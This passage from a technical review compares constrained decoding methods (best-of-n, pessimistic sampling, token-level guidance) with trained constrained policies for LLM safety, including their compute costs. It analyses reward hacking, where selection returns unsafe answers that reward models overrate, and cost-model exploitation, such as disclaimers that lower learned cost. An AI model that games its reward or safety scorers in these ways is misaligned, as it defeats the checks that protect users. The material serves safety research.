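With Beaver as the reward model, the rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% at $n = 1$ to 13.4% at $n = 256$. When Skywork-Reward-V2 replaced Beaver, with the same candidates, filter decisions and safety labels, the rate fell to 6.8%.

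Safety hacking can happen in two ways, and separating them explains the reversal. Either every candidate that passes the filter is unsafe, or both kinds pass and the best unsafe one outscores the best safe one:

| | $n = 1$ | $n = 256$, Beaver | $n = 256$, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only unsafe candidates pass | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe candidate outscores the safe ones | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
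| Total, before rounding | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

With a single draw, candidates don't compete, so the second term is zero and the first term equals the total. With more draws, at least one safe candidate is more likely to pass, and the first term falls to 1.6%. The choice of reward model can't affect the first term, which depends only on the candidates and the filter. The second term grows as the two kinds of candidate appear together more often. With Beaver, this increase is larger than the fall in the first term, while with Skywork it offsets only part of that fall.

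Beaver gave high scores to unsafe responses more often than to safe ones, and Skywork did the opposite. This is probably because Beaver was trained only on Safe RLHF's helpfulness rankings, which can favour dangerous detail over a refusal. Skywork is a general-purpose reward model and presumably learned to give some harmful answers lower scores. Separating reward from cost makes a limit easy to adjust, but if this explanation is right, it also removes a reward penalty that could help reject harmful responses the cost model misses.

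As $n$ grew, the learned reward of Beaver's selections rose, but their scores from GPT-5-mini, which rated safety and usefulness together, fell. The HarmBench classifier is also a learned model, so some of the measured failures may be classification errors. Such errors can't easily explain the difference between Beaver and Skywork, since both comparisons used the same labels. All of the prompts were harmful requests, so failure rates on ordinary requests would presumably be much lower.

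A second filter, ShieldGemma-2B, gave a similar but weaker pattern with Beaver. Safety hacking rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, the part due to competition reached 13.8%, and an unsafe candidate won 35% of the contests that included both safe and unsafe candidates. The decoder's abstention rate also fell from 14.2% to 1.3% of prompts. As a share of all prompts, including abstentions, unsafe responses therefore rose from roughly 10% to 15%, a larger increase than the quoted rates suggest.

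These experiments filter responses by cost and then rank them by reward. A decoder that ranks by $r - \lambda c$ can exploit the cost model's errors more directly. Suppose two responses have the same reward and true costs of 1 and −1, but the cost model gives the first −3 and the second −1. With $\tau = 0$, both pass the filter and tie in the ranking. The penalised score is $2\lambda$ higher for the first, because the cost model underestimates its cost by 4. The hinge penalty avoids this failure because it is zero for all costs below the threshold.

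### Limiting concentration on a few responses

The chi-squared approach also applies after filtering. Wachi and colleagues take the reference policy restricted to responses that pass the filter, and let $\kappa$ be the unsafe share of its output. If $C$ is the coverage coefficient of the final policy relative to this restricted one, the final policy's probability $P$ of returning an unsafe response satisfies

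$$|P - \kappa| \le \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}.$$

With $\kappa = 2.5\%$, as in the simulation, a policy with $C = 1.1$ returns an unsafe response at most 7.4% of the time, and a policy with $C = 2$ does so at most 18% of the time. Choosing the best of 100 passing candidates gives $C \approx 50$, for which the bound exceeds 100%.

Nothing in this formula reduces $\kappa$ itself. If the filter passes responses with a safety score of at least $b$, and the score's mean squared error is $m$, then

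$$\kappa \le \frac{m}{b^2 q},$$

where $q$ is again the probability that a draw passes. With $m = 0.01$ and $b = 0.95$, the unsafe share is at most 1.4% when 80% of draws pass, but it can be as high as 55% when only 2% pass. The few responses that pass on a difficult prompt therefore deserve more suspicion than those on an easy one, and drawing more samples until something passes doesn't remove that concern.

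Constrained pessimistic sampling, or cPes, puts the principle into practice:

1. Draw and filter $n$ responses as in constrained best-of-n.
2. Limit the remaining rewards to a fixed range, so that no extreme score can dominate.
3. Give each response the weight $w_i = \max\big(0, (r_i - \nu)/\beta_\chi\big)$, with $\nu$ chosen so that the weights average one.
4. Return one response at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

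(Here $\beta_\chi$ sets the strength of the chi-squared penalty. The paper calls it $\beta$, and calls $\nu$ $\lambda$.)

The earlier candidates A, C and D have rewards 2, 3 and 1. Setting $\beta_\chi = 1$ gives $\nu = 1$ and weights of 1, 2 and 0, so the decoder returns C two-thirds of the time and A one-third of the time. Soft best-of-n with $\beta = 1$ also returned C 67% of the time, but it occasionally returned D. At $\beta_\chi = 0.1$, the decoder always returns C, and at $\beta_\chi = 10$ it chooses almost evenly among the three.

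If the allowed rewards span a range of width $R$, no weight can exceed $1 + R/\beta_\chi$. With $R = 4$, $\beta_\chi = 1$ and 100 passing candidates, no candidate has more than a 5% chance of being returned. The coverage coefficient has the same upper limit as the weights, which gives a bound that doesn't depend on $n$:

$$P \le \kappa + \sqrt{\frac{R}{\beta_\chi}\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}.$$

In the simulation, this formula gives an upper bound of 34% unsafe responses at $\beta_\chi = 1$, but the measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every sample size. The bound is loose, and it is useful mainly because it does not increase with $n$. The protection still depends on a strong enough penalty. At 8,192 draws, the unsafe rate was 4.2% with $\beta_\chi = 0.1$ and 15.2% with $\beta_\chi = 0.02$.

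In the language-model experiment, cPes with Beaver also kept safety hacking closer to the rate for a random choice among passing candidates. With Skywork, its rate was higher than that of constrained best-of-n (8.7% compared with 6.8% at $n = 256$). The limit on $|P - \kappa|$ keeps a policy from fully concentrating on safe responses as well as from concentrating on unsafe ones. Skywork tended to rank safe responses highest, which helped constrained best-of-n because it returns the top response. cPes spread its choice over more candidates, including some unsafe ones.

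Yu and colleagues found the same difficulty with distribution-wide penalties, which protect against a bad reward model but lose some of the benefit of a good one. Choosing between them requires some evidence about which group the reward model scores higher. Skywork's good results up to 256 samples don't settle this for larger $n$, because the ordering could change further into the tail.

### Adaptive search and token-level guidance

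Wachi and colleagues' theorems apply only when the decoder draws $n$ independent samples from one fixed policy, filters them once and then ranks them once. The theorems do not cover beam search, tree search or methods in which a model revises its own answer, because earlier scores in those methods determine which candidates come next. They also do not cover token-level methods such as controlled decoding and value-filtered decoding.

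Wachi and colleagues suggest that such methods may amplify errors more strongly because they repeatedly steer towards high scores, but they don't prove or measure this. InferenceGuard, for example, selects among blocks in four rounds, so if the cost model underestimates the cost of early text, that text can influence all later candidates. Prefix value models also add prediction errors. But early checks could help by steering the response away from a harmful direction before there is a complete harmful answer that the filter might miss. A developer can't determine from the best-of-n bounds which effect is larger.

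## Comparison with trained constrained policies

Training and decoding can pursue the same constrained objective with the same reward and cost models, so they can be compared directly. Chittepu and colleagues made this comparison for LARA, which ranks candidates by $r - \lambda c$ with a calibrated multiplier $\lambda$. A policy trained with Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best, and calibrated best-of-n was the strongest of the decoding methods.

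### The LARA comparison

Every method started from the same reference policies, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. Chittepu and colleagues trained these policies separately with Safe RLHF and SafeDPO. For Safe RLHF, they used its published settings and the same cost limits as LARA. SafeDPO needs no reward or cost model. It reverses each comparison in which annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, then runs direct preference optimization on the edited comparisons.

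The decoders were best-of-20 and three token-level methods: ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q, the version of controlled decoding whose value model learns from its own next-token predictions. All the decoders ran with no penalty, with the calibrated multiplier (0.6 for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen) and with a larger one (2.0 and 3.0, respectively).

The test used 1,024 BeaverTails prompts for Llama and 256 for Qwen, where they left out PARGS. Two sets of scores measured the results. One came from the public Beaver reward and cost models, which have seven billion parameters each, and the other from GPT-4o-mini, which rated helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10. Chittepu and colleagues published the scores only as plots and discuss only the Llama results in detail, so the order of the methods is more informative than the size of the gaps:

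| Method (Llama) | According to the Beaver models | According to GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Best balance | Best balance |
| SafeDPO | Less helpful than calibrated best-of-20, similar harmlessness | About level with best-of-20 |
| Best-of-20, calibrated | Best balance among decoders | Almost the same at every multiplier |
| CD-Q | Less helpful than the unsteered model, most harmless of the token-level methods | Best token-level method |
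| ARGS and PARGS | Less helpful than the unsteered model, but more harmless | Poor helpfulness |

Safe RLHF probably leads LARA because training can make good responses common even if the reference policy rarely generates them, while 20 draws usually miss such responses. Both methods used the same cost limit, so a stricter limit can't explain the lead.

Matching SafeDPO is a modest achievement. Du and colleagues call SafeDPO's way of learning about cost inefficient and its performance limited, although they propose a competing method. Chittepu and colleagues also had to write their own versions of SafeDPO and CD-Q because no public code existed, so a weak result for either method could partly reflect the reimplementation.

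Safe RLHF may not be the strongest trained policy either. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, human evaluators compared the paper's model, CS-RLHF, with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They judged CS-RLHF's response more harmless on 677 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 455. They judged CS-RLHF's response more helpful on 602 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 503. Although the prompts came from the CS-RLHF team's own test set, the gap between decoding and the best available training could be wider than the LARA experiment indicates.

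Ji and colleagues' results allow a second, indirect comparison, because Beaver-7B-v3 is a Safe RLHF policy trained from Alpaca-7B. Simple selection was again less safe than training. A single Beaver response stayed within the study's safety budget 76% of the time, against 59% for budget-aware best-of-128 on Alpaca without Safe RLHF. InferenceGuard, a search that bans failed tokens, beat Beaver on both safety and reward when run on Alpaca with its critic. The comparison favours decoding, because the same cost model guided the search and measured its safety.

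### Why the GPT ratings barely moved

Chittepu and colleagues attribute the flat ratings of best-of-20 to the judge. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings were strongly correlated (0.73, against 0.13 for the Beaver models), so both may measure overall quality. A gain in harmlessness and a loss in helpfulness would then largely cancel out in each rating. They therefore recommend the Beaver models for judging the trade-off and GPT-4o-mini as a check on overall quality.

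This is only partly convincing. The same judge gave higher harmlessness ratings to CD-Q, ARGS and PARGS as $\lambda$ increased, so it can detect a penalty's effect when that effect is large enough. The correlation of 0.73 is also computed across very different methods. A decoder that damages the text will get low ratings on both scales, and a few such decoders can produce a high correlation even if the judge separates helpfulness from harm within best-of-20. A low correlation doesn't show that the Beaver models measure two things well either, since two sets of random numbers would have a correlation near zero.

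A simpler explanation is that the penalty had little effect. For Llama, the calibrated penalty lowered the average cost of best-of-20 by only 0.63. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a cost 0.63 lower than another's has a 65% chance of being the less harmful one in a comparison, where 50% would mean no difference. A difference that small could easily fail to show up on a ten-point scale.

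The Beaver models may react more strongly because they resemble the models that selected the responses. The Safe RLHF group produced both the Beaver models and the BeaverTails data on which Chittepu and colleagues trained their own scorers, so the two sets of models probably share some errors. Human raters could settle the question by comparing the responses chosen with and without the penalty, for prompts where the two differ.

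### Selecting from a trained policy

A developer can also train a policy and then select among its responses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that a safety-trained policy is a better source of candidates because it is already more likely to generate the responses that selection is meant to find. In its best-of-10 test, described earlier, a human expert rated as safe 95% of the responses selected from CS-RLHF, compared with 61% of those selected from Safe RLHF.

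The test had no single-response control, but a separate experiment in the same paper had people judge single responses to another random sample of prompts:

| Policy | One response: safe | One response: safe and helpful | Best-of-10: safe | Best-of-10: safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 59.2% | 61% | 55% |
| CS-RLHF | 93.6% | 90.3% | 95% | 91% |

Selection produced no visible gain for either policy. With 80 prompts, the 61% figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, so a moderate gain or loss could have gone undetected. The single-response experiment also tested the differences in training between the two policies separately. Replacing only Safe RLHF's cost model raised the safe share from 64.0% to 75.3%, replacing only its training objective raised it to 70.3%, and replacing both raised it to 93.6%.

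The result for Safe RLHF is surprising. If each response had an independent 64% chance of being safe, all ten would be unsafe for only about one prompt in 27,000. Yet the expert judged the selected response unsafe for 31 of the 80 prompts. Either the policy answers some prompts unsafely almost every time, or the scores ranked unsafe candidates above safe ones, which is the safety hacking of the previous section. The published counts don't distinguish between these, although the expert found nearly all of the unsafe selections helpful, as one would expect if the reward model had favoured them. (The counts for Safe RLHF are 49 safe, 76 helpful and 44 both, which imply at least 81 responses, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

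Ji and colleagues found a much larger benefit on Beaver, where budget-aware best-of-128 raised the share of responses within the budget from 76% to 97%. They measured that share with the learned cost model, whereas the 61% is based on a person's judgments, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Training can also make selection among samples less effective. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses this problem in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer. After such training, best-of-n gives worse results at large $n$. The paper proposes training directly for the highest reward among $k$ samples instead of the average reward of a single sample. A developer who plans to use best-of-n with a constrained policy might need a similar objective.

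### Overoptimisation by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n

The standard comparison of how the two approaches exploit a reward model is older and has no cost constraint. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judgement. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

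Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, measured relative to the starting policy, closely followed these two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a_1 - b_1 d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a_2 - b_2 \log d)$$

The constants depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and that curve then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

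Both curves rise and then fall. Best-of-n peaks at $d = a_1/(2b_1)$ and loses its whole gain at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a_2/b_2 - 1}$ and loses its whole gain at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. It also peaked at a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n.

That doesn't make reinforcement learning less likely to exploit errors in the learned reward. A policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which adds KL divergence without any optimisation. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. When they plotted the gold score against the learned score instead, the methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between learned and gold scores at first, but it eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

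Most of their reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When they added one, the learned score at a given KL divergence rose, but the gold score did not, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. If the result holds for Safe RLHF, the KL penalty in that method limits how far the policy moves but does not make the movement safer.

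Tests from 2026 confirm that decoders can still over-optimize newer reward models. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* applied best-of-n with up to 48 samples to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. The learned reward kept rising while accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* found the same pattern in ARGS. Weighting the reward more heavily raised the average reward, but the share of responses that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the alternative dropped below 40%. Capping the reward at each token prevented this. The idea came from earlier work on training, so at least one remedy applies to both training and decoding.

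### Do trained policies learn to fool their cost models?

None of these experiments follows a constrained policy through training to find the point where true safety starts to fall. But some figures in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* allow a rough check. The researchers generated responses to 1,000 prompts with each of two trained policies, scored them with both cost models, and had experts label the ones that passed:

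| Responses from | Passed by CS-RLHF cost model | Unsafe among these | Passed by Safe RLHF cost model | Unsafe among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 786 | 72 (9.2%) | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| CS-RLHF | 898 | 56 (6.2%) | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |

Among the responses that passed the filter, the unsafe share was about 1.5 times as high for Safe RLHF as for CS-RLHF, whichever cost model did the filtering. CS-RLHF therefore appears to be the safer policy. The table shows no sign that either policy learned to exploit its own cost model during training, which would have made the unsafe share unusually high when that model filtered the policy's responses.

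This is weak evidence because two of the four counts are very small. Oddly, the Safe RLHF cost model passed fewer than a tenth of the responses from a policy trained to keep that kind of cost low. Either the prompts were much harder than those used in training or the setup differed in some way.

### Which approach is more exploitable?

The best argument for selection is that the reference policy limits what it can return. Best-of-$n$ can return a response only if one of its $n$ draws produces it, so it can make a response at most $n$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. If the reference policy produces a certain dangerous answer once in 100,000 responses, best-of-20 returns it at most once in 5,000, even if the scoring models give it perfect scores.

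A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection. The KL divergence for best-of-20 is at most 2.05, but a trained policy with the same divergence could give the dangerous answer 22% of the time. A developer can also reduce the pressure on the scores at any moment by lowering $n$, but to do this with a trained policy, the developer has to train it further or return to an earlier version.

Best-of-n decoding also makes it easier to train the reward and cost models on data that resemble the responses they will score. It always draws from the same reference policy, so annotators can judge samples from that policy. When a constrained policy is trained instead, it changes during training and may begin to write responses unlike any that the scoring models learned from. Dai and colleagues partly dealt with this by collecting new judgements of the updated model's responses between rounds.

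The same limit applies to selection when the reference policy rarely writes good answers. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) measured this for an image generator, using 398 prompts and a public version of the model that others had trained with reinforcement learning. On the four-fifths of prompts that didn't specify a position, the best of 16 images from the base model was about as good as one image from the trained model. On prompts such as "one object left of another", people found a correct image among eight base images only 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. The trained model also solved 20 prompts that the base model missed in 128 attempts, and 1,024 attempts recovered only half of them. Safety may work differently, but Ji and colleagues saw something similar with Alpaca, where about a third of prompts had no response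 within the budget after 500 draws.

Best-of-n selection can also exploit different scoring errors on each prompt. An overrated response that could occur for only one prompt has little effect on training, which averages over many prompts, but best-of-n returns it whenever it is sampled and scores highest. Training presumably exploits errors that are consistent across prompts. For example, if a disclaimer lowers the learned cost regardless of what follows it, a policy can learn to add one to every harmful answer, even where the reference policy almost never would. Sriraman and Block prove that, under mild conditions on the reward model, well-tuned best-of-n is optimal for win rate, the chance that its response beats another in a comparison. They also find that it remains open to reward hacking and propose a variant that provably prevents this.

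A developer can test a trained policy before release and reject it if it fails, as in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. People could also rate successive versions and keep the one from before quality declined. A developer can test a decoder with fixed $n$ and $\tau$ in the same way, which limits the advantage of training. But decoding is attractive partly because $n$ and $\tau$ are easy to change, and each change requires a new test.

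After release, a decoder still checks every answer, while a trained policy relies on what it learned. On 120 unfamiliar jailbreak prompts, the CS-RLHF cost model classified 98 responses from Safe RLHF as unsafe, compared with 14 from CS-RLHF. A filter using that cost model would have withheld all 112 of these unsafe responses. The counts favour CS-RLHF because it was trained with the same cost model, and they omit any harm that the model missed.

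The evidence doesn't show that either approach is generally more exploitable. Best-of-$n$ with a small $n$ has a firm limit on how much it can amplify a rare failure, and training has no such limit. When $n$ is large, the limit offers little protection.

### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison would give both methods the same starting model and the same reward and cost models, and would compare them at the same distance from the starting model. If the reward and cost models differed, the comparison would partly measure which scorers are better. *RewardBench 2* (2025) notes that comparisons between best-of-n and reinforcement learning are valid in some contexts and that one can measure the KL divergence of best-of-n from any other policy. For a trained policy, a developer can estimate the KL divergence from the starting model by averaging $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's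 own responses.

Gao and colleagues warn that equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation, which applies to comparing the decoder with the trained policy. A single point for each method also can't show whether either has passed its peak in true safety or helpfulness. A better design would vary $n$ for the decoder and the amount of training for the policy, and plot true safety and helpfulness against both the learned scores and the KL divergence.

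The judge must also be independent of the scorers. In Bhatnagar, people put best-of-16 behind the trained model by 5.5 percentage points in one check and 6.5 in another. In the first check, the gap was about twice as large under an automatic judge similar to the training reward, and it disappeared under one similar to the model that picked the images. In the LARA comparison, the Beaver models resemble the scorers behind both Safe RLHF and best-of-20, so it's hard to tell which method they favour.

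The studies meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Study | Same scorers? | Same starting model? | Distance | Judge | Cost limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chittepu and colleagues | Apparently, for Safe RLHF; SafeDPO uses none | Yes | Not reported | Beaver models, GPT-4o-mini | Yes |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, best-of-10 | Selection only | No untrained model in the test | Not reported | One human expert | Yes |
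| Gao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Measured throughout | Gold reward model | No |
| Bhatnagar | No | Yes | Not matched | People and two automatic judges | No |

None of these studies meets every condition for a constrained policy. Gao and colleagues come closest, but they use a single reward and a simulated judge. Chittepu and colleagues have the right methods and starting models. They could add much of what is missing by reporting the KL divergence of their Safe RLHF policy, testing several values of $n$ and several stages of training, and having people label the responses.

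## Compute, latency and when retraining is cheaper

Retraining takes a lot of compute once, before release, and afterwards each answer takes no more compute than it did with the original model. Constrained decoding needs little preparation but repeats its extra work for every request, so which approach uses less compute overall depends on the number of requests.

### Counting the operations

A language model with $P$ parameters performs about $2P$ arithmetic operations for each token it writes, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A scoring model needs about the same for each token it reads. Best-of-n writes $n$ responses and runs each through a reward model with $P_r$ parameters and a cost model with $P_c$, so compared with one plain response it takes

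$$n\left(1 + \frac{P_r + P_c}{P}\right)$$

times as much work. With three seven-billion-parameter models and $n = 16$, this factor is 48, and two-thirds of the work is scoring. With a 70-billion-parameter language model and the same scorers, it would be about 19. (The count leaves out the prompt, which the decoder can process once for all the candidates, and the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text.)

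Constrained best-of-n can save some of this work without changing its answers. If the cost model runs first, the reward model scores only the responses that pass. When a fifth pass, the factor drops from 48 to 35. A decoder that ranks by $r - \lambda c$ can't do this, because it needs both scores for every candidate.

A token-level decoder generates one response but scores $k$ possible next tokens at every step. If the scorers store their intermediate results for the text so far (a key-value cache), each scorer processes only one new token per candidate, and the factor is $1 + k(P_r+P_c)/P$, or 21 for $k = 10$. Without the cache, the scorers must reprocess the response so far for every candidate. This averages about 250 tokens per candidate for a 500-token response, and raises the factor to about 5,000.

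FaRMA, a method from *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025), removes the dependence on $k$. Its scorer reads the text once and outputs a value for every token in the vocabulary, much as a language model outputs a probability for each. With one such scorer for reward and another for cost, the factor would be only 3. The value-filtered decoder described earlier could then check the whole vocabulary at each step instead of a small sample, so it would never miss a passing token because it wasn't sampled.

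The published method handles only reward, though, and its training favours beginnings that the model *can* extend into the best responses. That is reasonable for reward, but a cost scorer trained the same way would be too lenient, because it would accept a beginning with one safe ending and many harmful ones. *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, a University of Waterloo thesis that covers FaRMA and the earlier PARGS, also presents a reward-guided decoder that adds "only a minor overhead", but a constraint would again require a second scorer.

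Block search generates as many tokens as best-of-n for the same number of candidates. With full-size scorers and a cache, it also uses the same compute, which is 48 times that of a plain response for 16 candidates. Replacing the scorers with a 0.7-billion-parameter critic during the search, as in InferenceGuard, reduces that scoring to at most a tenth of the generation work, but the reward and cost models must still score the finished candidates. Scoring all 16 brings the total to about 50 times a plain response, so the critic saves no compute unless it first cuts the number of candidates. Cutting them to four brings the total to about 26 times.

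### Why elapsed time grows less

Doing 48 times the arithmetic rarely makes a user wait 48 times as long, because a GPU has to fetch every parameter from memory to write one token, and that usually takes much longer than the arithmetic. A seven-billion-parameter model occupies about 14 gigabytes. A GPU that reads 2 terabytes per second and performs 300 trillion operations per second takes 7 milliseconds to fetch the parameters and 0.05 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token.

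Sixteen candidates generated in parallel share each fetch of the model's weights, so generating 500 tokens for each takes about 3.5 seconds, the same as for a single response. Scoring is faster because a scorer reads all the tokens of a finished response at once. Each of the two scorers takes about 0.4 seconds for the 16 responses. The total is about 4.2 seconds, 1.2 times the wait for a plain response.

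Real systems don't reach these peak rates, but measurements show the same pattern. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) reports that, in best-of-n, the reward model's GPU time was 33.5% of generation time for Mistral-7B, 29.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and 9.1% for Llama-3.1-70B. Two scorers at about 30% each would bring the total to 1.6 times the generation time, whereas counting operations for equal-sized models gives 3 times.

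This saving depends on spare capacity. A busy server already generates many users' responses in parallel, so 16 candidates for one user take the place of 15 other requests. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) gives three reasons why a larger batch takes longer: some candidates may wait for a free slot, the batch finishes only when its longest response does, and the extra text slows each decoding step for everyone. For the operator of a full server, the operation count is therefore a better guide to cost than the time on an idle machine.

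### Measured times

Ji and colleagues timed their decoders on V100 GPUs, with responses of at most 128 tokens. The first version of their paper gives these averages in seconds per prompt:

| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| RE-Control, penalty | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Best-of-100, penalty | 29 | 40 |
| Best-of-200, budget | 58 | 58 |
| Beam search, 128 samples, penalty | 32 | 64 |
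| Beam search, 128 samples, budget | 39 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard, direct costs | 65 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard, critic | 71 | 39 |
| ARGS, reward only | 82 | 94 |
| ARGS, penalty | 111 | 127 |

On Alpaca, best-of-500 took 145 seconds. Best-of-100 took 26 times as long as an unsteered response, although it requires roughly 300 times as much arithmetic. These times are rough, since penalised beam search took twice as long on Beaver as on Alpaca, a model of the same size.

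InferenceGuard's higher safety rate on Alpaca required 59 to 65 times the unsteered model's running time. In their revision, Ji and colleagues describe this as "minimal latency overhead in comparison to baselines". That is fair compared with ARGS or best-of-500, but budget-aware beam search was considerably faster on Alpaca, probably because InferenceGuard samples a second batch when the first one fails. On Beaver, where failures are rare, InferenceGuard and budget-aware beam search took exactly the same time.

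ARGS was slower than InferenceGuard even though it generates only one response, because its steps run one after another and at each step the reward model scores 20 candidate tokens before the language model can continue. Adding a cost model raised the time by about a third. RE-Control added less than 1.5 seconds because its value network is small.

Backtracking can be much faster than drawing several complete responses. Kang and colleagues measured over 40 seconds per prompt for best-of-10, about 7 for C-SafeGen's backtracking decoder, and under 5 when the guardrail model cached passages it had already approved. They don't give a time for plain generation. If best-of-10 generated its responses one after another, each took at least 4 seconds on average, and backtracking with the cache added very little time.

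Suppose a response has ten passages, and each passes the guardrail 80% of the time. Only 11% of complete responses pass, so a filter has to draw about nine to find one. A decoder that rewrites only the failed passages writes 1.25 times the text of one response. Without the cache, the guardrail would start from the beginning at every check and read 55 passages instead of ten. Speed doesn't affect whether C-SafeGen's certificate is valid, but a developer who changes the settings to save time has to certify the new ones.

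### When training pays for itself

The following break-even calculation is illustrative. A plain 500-token response from a seven-billion-parameter model takes $7 \times 10^{12}$ operations, and best-of-16 adds 47 times as much, or $3.3 \times 10^{14}$. If training a constrained policy takes $10^{21}$ operations, it costs less than best-of-16 after about 3 million responses. A service that answers 100,000 requests a day would get there in a month. Cheaper decoders move the point further out:

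| Decoder | Work relative to one plain response | Responses until training is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 48 | 3.0 million |
| Best-of-16, cost model first, a fifth pass | 35 | 4.2 million |
| Block search, 16 candidates, critic, four finalists | 26 | 5.8 million |
| Ten tokens scored per step, with cache | 21 | 7.1 million |
| All tokens scored in one pass | 3 | 71 million |

The table compares only cost. It assumes that each decoder would be good enough to replace training, but the previous section gives some reason to doubt this.

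The training estimate of $10^{21}$ operations is high, which favors decoding. In a method like Safe RLHF, generating a token takes $2P$ operations. If training uses separate value models for reward and cost, running them, the reference policy and the two scorers adds $10P$, and updating the policy and both value models adds $18P$. If all the models are the same size, the total is $30P$, so a training response takes 15 times as much compute as a plain one, and $10^{21}$ operations would cover about 9.5 million training responses. By this count, training uses less compute than best-of-16 once the number of served responses reaches about a third of the number used in training. Failed runs and the search for good settings would raise that fraction.

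Changes to the threshold or base model favour decoding. Training takes another $10^{21}$ operations for each new threshold. To recalibrate a penalised decoder, LARA's 40,000 calibration responses would take less than 0.1% of that at these sizes, and the same responses serve for every threshold. If twenty user groups each need their own limit, training has to be repeated twenty times, and for a group that sends fewer than 3 million requests, it never saves as much compute as it uses. Replacing the base model also means training again and restarting the count of requests needed to break even.

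A customer without access to the weights may not be able to train the model. Best-of-$n$ still works through a provider's interface, although the customer pays for all $n$ responses. Token-level methods also need the next-token probabilities, and InferenceGuard's critic needs the model's internal activations.

Retraining and constrained decoding need the same reward and cost models and the same annotated data, so these don't affect the break-even point. Decoding also needs a critic, but training one adds little compute. Ji and colleagues trained theirs for 50 passes over five responses to each of 37,400 prompts, which comes to roughly $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, including generating and scoring the responses.

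A developer may also add a cost check to every answer from a trained policy. One check by a seven-billion-parameter cost model doubles the compute of a plain response but moves the break-even point only from 3.0 to 3.1 million. The check also adds little delay. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports an average of 0.019 seconds for safety classifiers on eight A100 GPUs. Having the classifier write out its reasoning first increased that time by 171%, or by 35% when the reasoning was limited to one sentence.

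### Dropping weak candidates early

Best-of-n uses much of its compute to generate responses that the decoder will discard. Jacobson and colleagues describe two methods that stop generating some of these responses early. Speculative Rejection scores unfinished responses, predicts their final rewards from those scores and drops the weakest. ST-BoN compares the language model's internal activations early in each response and keeps the response that agrees most with the others.

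Suppose a decoder starts 16 responses of 500 tokens each, keeps the best eight after 100 tokens and the best four after 200. It generates 3,600 tokens instead of 8,000, or 55% fewer.

A final cost check still enforces the constraint, but abstentions become more common. If each response is feasible with probability 0.2, independently of its reward, the chance that at least one is feasible falls from 97% with 16 finished responses to 59% with four. The chance falls further if the reward model gives harmful detail higher scores, because it then drops the feasible candidates. ST-BoN has a similar weakness on harmful prompts. If most of the reference policy's answers to a prompt are unsafe, the answer that agrees best with the others is probably unsafe too.

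Rejecting candidates by cost is safer. If step costs are never negative, dropping a response as soon as it exceeds its budget never discards one that would have finished within the limit. With other cost models, a candidate that looks too costly early on may still finish within the limit.

### Adapting the number of draws

Easy prompts need few candidates. If 80% of responses are feasible, a decoder that stops at the first feasible one draws 1.25 on average. But drawing one at a time loses the speed of generating responses in parallel, so Jacobson and colleagues allow at most two batches. After the first batch, their decoder compares the expected improvement from a second with the extra compute and latency.

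To apply the same costs to every prompt, the decoder converts each reward to $u$, the share of the reference policy's responses that would score lower. If the best response so far is at level $u$, a second batch of $m$ responses raises the level on average by

$$(1-u) - \frac{1 - u^{m+1}}{m+1}.$$

For $m = 8$ this is 0.104 when $u = 0.8$ and 0.009 when $u = 0.95$. Suppose the penalty is 0.0003 per response and 0.03 per second of waiting, close to the weights in one of Jacobson and colleagues' illustrations. If the second batch is expected to take one second, its total penalty is about 0.032, so the decoder draws it at $u = 0.8$ and stops at $u = 0.95$. If it is expected to take four seconds, the penalty is about 0.122 and the decoder stops in both cases.

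A busy server or a long prompt slows both batches, so the decoder can predict the second batch's time from the first's without monitoring the server. It must also estimate $u$, using a regression fitted in advance on other prompts.

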